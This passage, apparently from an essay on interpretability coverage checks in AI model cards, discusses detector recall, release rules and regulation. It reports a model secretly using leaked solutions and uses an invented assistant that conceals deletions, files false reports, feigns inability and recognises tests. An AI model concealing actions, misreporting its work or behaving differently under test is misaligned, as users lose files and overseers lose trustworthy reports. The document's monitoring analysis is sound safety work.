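To report coverage, a card would need to give the full list of concepts, the recall of the detector for each one (the share of real cases it flags), and the concepts for which no detector worked. The Mythos Preview card names the kinds of concept in its search but doesn't list the concepts or give recall for the features. It discloses one apparent gap, the missing feature for awareness of a grader, but only because another tool had found the concept in one episode. The September card gives ten patterns that the investigator found, without rates, recall or a list of concepts to look for. Neither card claims to report coverage, so these omissions limit what readers can infer but are not errors.

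A developer could estimate recall from a search like the one in April by also reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If people confirm $c$ cases among the flagged transcripts, and a share $q$ of the sample from the $U$ unflagged transcripts turns out to contain the concept, then

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{c}{c + qU}$$

Suppose a search flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm 100 of them as real cases. The reviewers then read 1,000 of the other 99,000 transcripts and find two more cases. The estimated number of missed cases is $0.002 \times 99{,}000 = 198$, so recall is about 34%. Even if they had found none, the upper bound on $q$ would be 0.3%, which allows for 296 missed cases and a recall as low as 25%.

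When a concept is rare, finding enough examples in random transcripts takes a long time. It is faster to use tasks that often produce the behaviour. Anthropic has a set of coding tasks in which the files contain the solution, and Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A person can check the labels against the files, so running a detector on those transcripts would measure its recall for undisclosed copying. Its recall may be different for other kinds of concealment.

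### What a usable report contains

The main result should be a table with one row per concept, along with enough information for someone else to interpret it:

- *The model version.* Anthropic ran many of the analyses above on early snapshots. It also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a feature that worked on a snapshot needs another test on the final model.
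- *The list and its date.* The developer should fix the concepts before seeing any results, and mark later additions. Otherwise, it could quietly drop a concept for which every detector failed.
- *The labels.* This includes who assigned them and how often they agreed.
- *The threshold.* Recall means little without the false positive rate, and the report should describe the transcripts on which the developer measured it.
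- *Counts.* Each percentage needs its numerator and denominator, in a stated unit such as turns or conversations.
- *Failures.* Concepts without a working detector keep their rows.

The table below gives illustrative numbers for an invented assistant that tidies users' files and reports what it did. The developer measured the probes' AUROCs on data from a source not used in training. A classifier given only the words scored no higher than 0.62 on any concept. The developer set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate, then confirmed it on 2,000 other ordinary transcripts, where 20 false alarms put the 95% interval for the rate at 0.6% to 1.5%. An opportunity is a run in which the behaviour could have occurred.

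| Concept | Definition | Model test (probe AUROC) | Dictionary test | Test items | Recall at 1% false positives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | The assistant states something about the task that its record contradicts | 0.99 | Working feature | 600 opportunities, 3 failures | 166 of 200 (83%) | Release with monitoring |
| Concealed action | Its report leaves out an action that the user would want to know about | 0.90 | Missing | 30 opportunities, 2 failures | 60 of 200 (30%) | Delay |
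| Feigned inability | It says it cannot do something that its record shows it can do | 0.98 | Missing | 1,000 opportunities, 0 failures | 144 of 200 (72%) | Release, using the probe as a monitor |
| Test awareness | It treats the current task as a test | 0.80 | Present only in combination | 400 tasks, each in a plain and a realistic version | 26 of 200 (13%) | Repeat the clean tests in realistic versions |

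For test awareness, the 200 positive examples are transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, each cut off just before that statement. Recall may be different when the model suspects a test but never writes it down. Test awareness is not a failure in itself, so its row has no failure count.

The column for recall shows why AUROC alone is a poor basis for a verdict. If a detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread on positive and negative examples, its recall at a false positive rate of $\alpha$ is

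$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. An AUROC of 0.99 then corresponds to a recall of 83% at a 1% false positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.90 to only 30%. Many readers would consider 0.90 a good score, but the detector misses most concealments.

### The row that should delay the release

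The assistant concealed a deletion in two of the 30 runs that gave it the opportunity, or 6.7%. Suppose users give it a million tasks, and it deletes something by mistake in 1% of them. If it concealed 6.7% of those 10,000 deletions, it would conceal about 670. The probe would flag about 200 of these and miss 470. It would also flag about 10,000 honest reports, so only about one in 50 of its flags would be correct.

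The failure rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 22%, so there could be about 80 to 2,200 concealed deletions. This uncertainty doesn't justify release, because even at the lowest rate dozens of people would lose files without being told. The developer can also reduce the uncertainty quickly by giving the assistant a tool that sometimes deletes a file, as described earlier.

The developer could retrain the model, since more tests will not fix the behaviour. It would then need to run at least 299 new trials with no failures to bound the failure rate at 1%, and to retest the probe, because retraining may change how the model represents the concept. If the release cannot wait, the developer could remove the assistant's permission to delete files, or have ordinary software show the user a list of deleted files so that the user no longer depends on the assistant's report. Either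 change would make the low recall much less important.

The missing dictionary feature barely affects this verdict, because the developer should delay even if the SAE had a feature with the same 30% recall.

### The row that should not

Feigned inability also lacks a dictionary feature, so it would look like the same kind of gap in a report that gave only dictionary coverage. But the model never feigned inability in 1,000 trials where it could have, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, provided that the trials were independent. The probe works on new data and would catch most cases if the behaviour appeared later. Waiting for a larger SAE would delay release substantially and add little protection.

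The row for test awareness weakens this result somewhat. If the assistant recognised the 1,000 tasks as tests, it may behave differently with users. The developer should repeat a few hundred of them in more realistic versions, and perhaps also while inhibiting test awareness. If a new failure appears, the developer should reconsider the verdict. A weak detector for test awareness is not enough on its own to stop the release, because the developer can make its tests more realistic without a working detector.

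It helps to write the rule for delaying release before running the tests, because a developer who chose the limits after seeing the table could make any row pass. The rule behind the verdicts above is to delay if a failure would seriously harm users, the upper bound on the failure rate is above 1%, and recall is below 50%. Concealed actions meet both numerical conditions, false reports meet only the one on failure rate, and feigned inability meets neither. Another developer could reasonably choose stricter limits for a model that controls bank accounts.

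Anthropic says it decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and that its own safety policy did not require the decision. This is therefore not an example of a white-box result delaying a release.

### Legal requirements and safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to publishing regular risk reports. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must also publish a discussion of how the model's capabilities and propensities change the analysis. White-box results can contribute to that discussion, but the commitment, as Anthropic describes it, covers the overall risk assessment and does not set a minimum number of concepts or a minimum recall.

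Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the laws and codes that apply to its models, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The EU code covers loss of control, so a table like the one above would be relevant evidence.

A coverage check can be relevant to a legal duty without being required by it. A developer could try to meet a general duty to assess loss of control with behavioural tests alone. A rule that made coverage checks compulsory would have to refer to internal representations, or to a standard of evidence that behavioural tests cannot meet. To be enforceable, it would also have to specify who chooses the concepts, since coverage depends on who writes the list.
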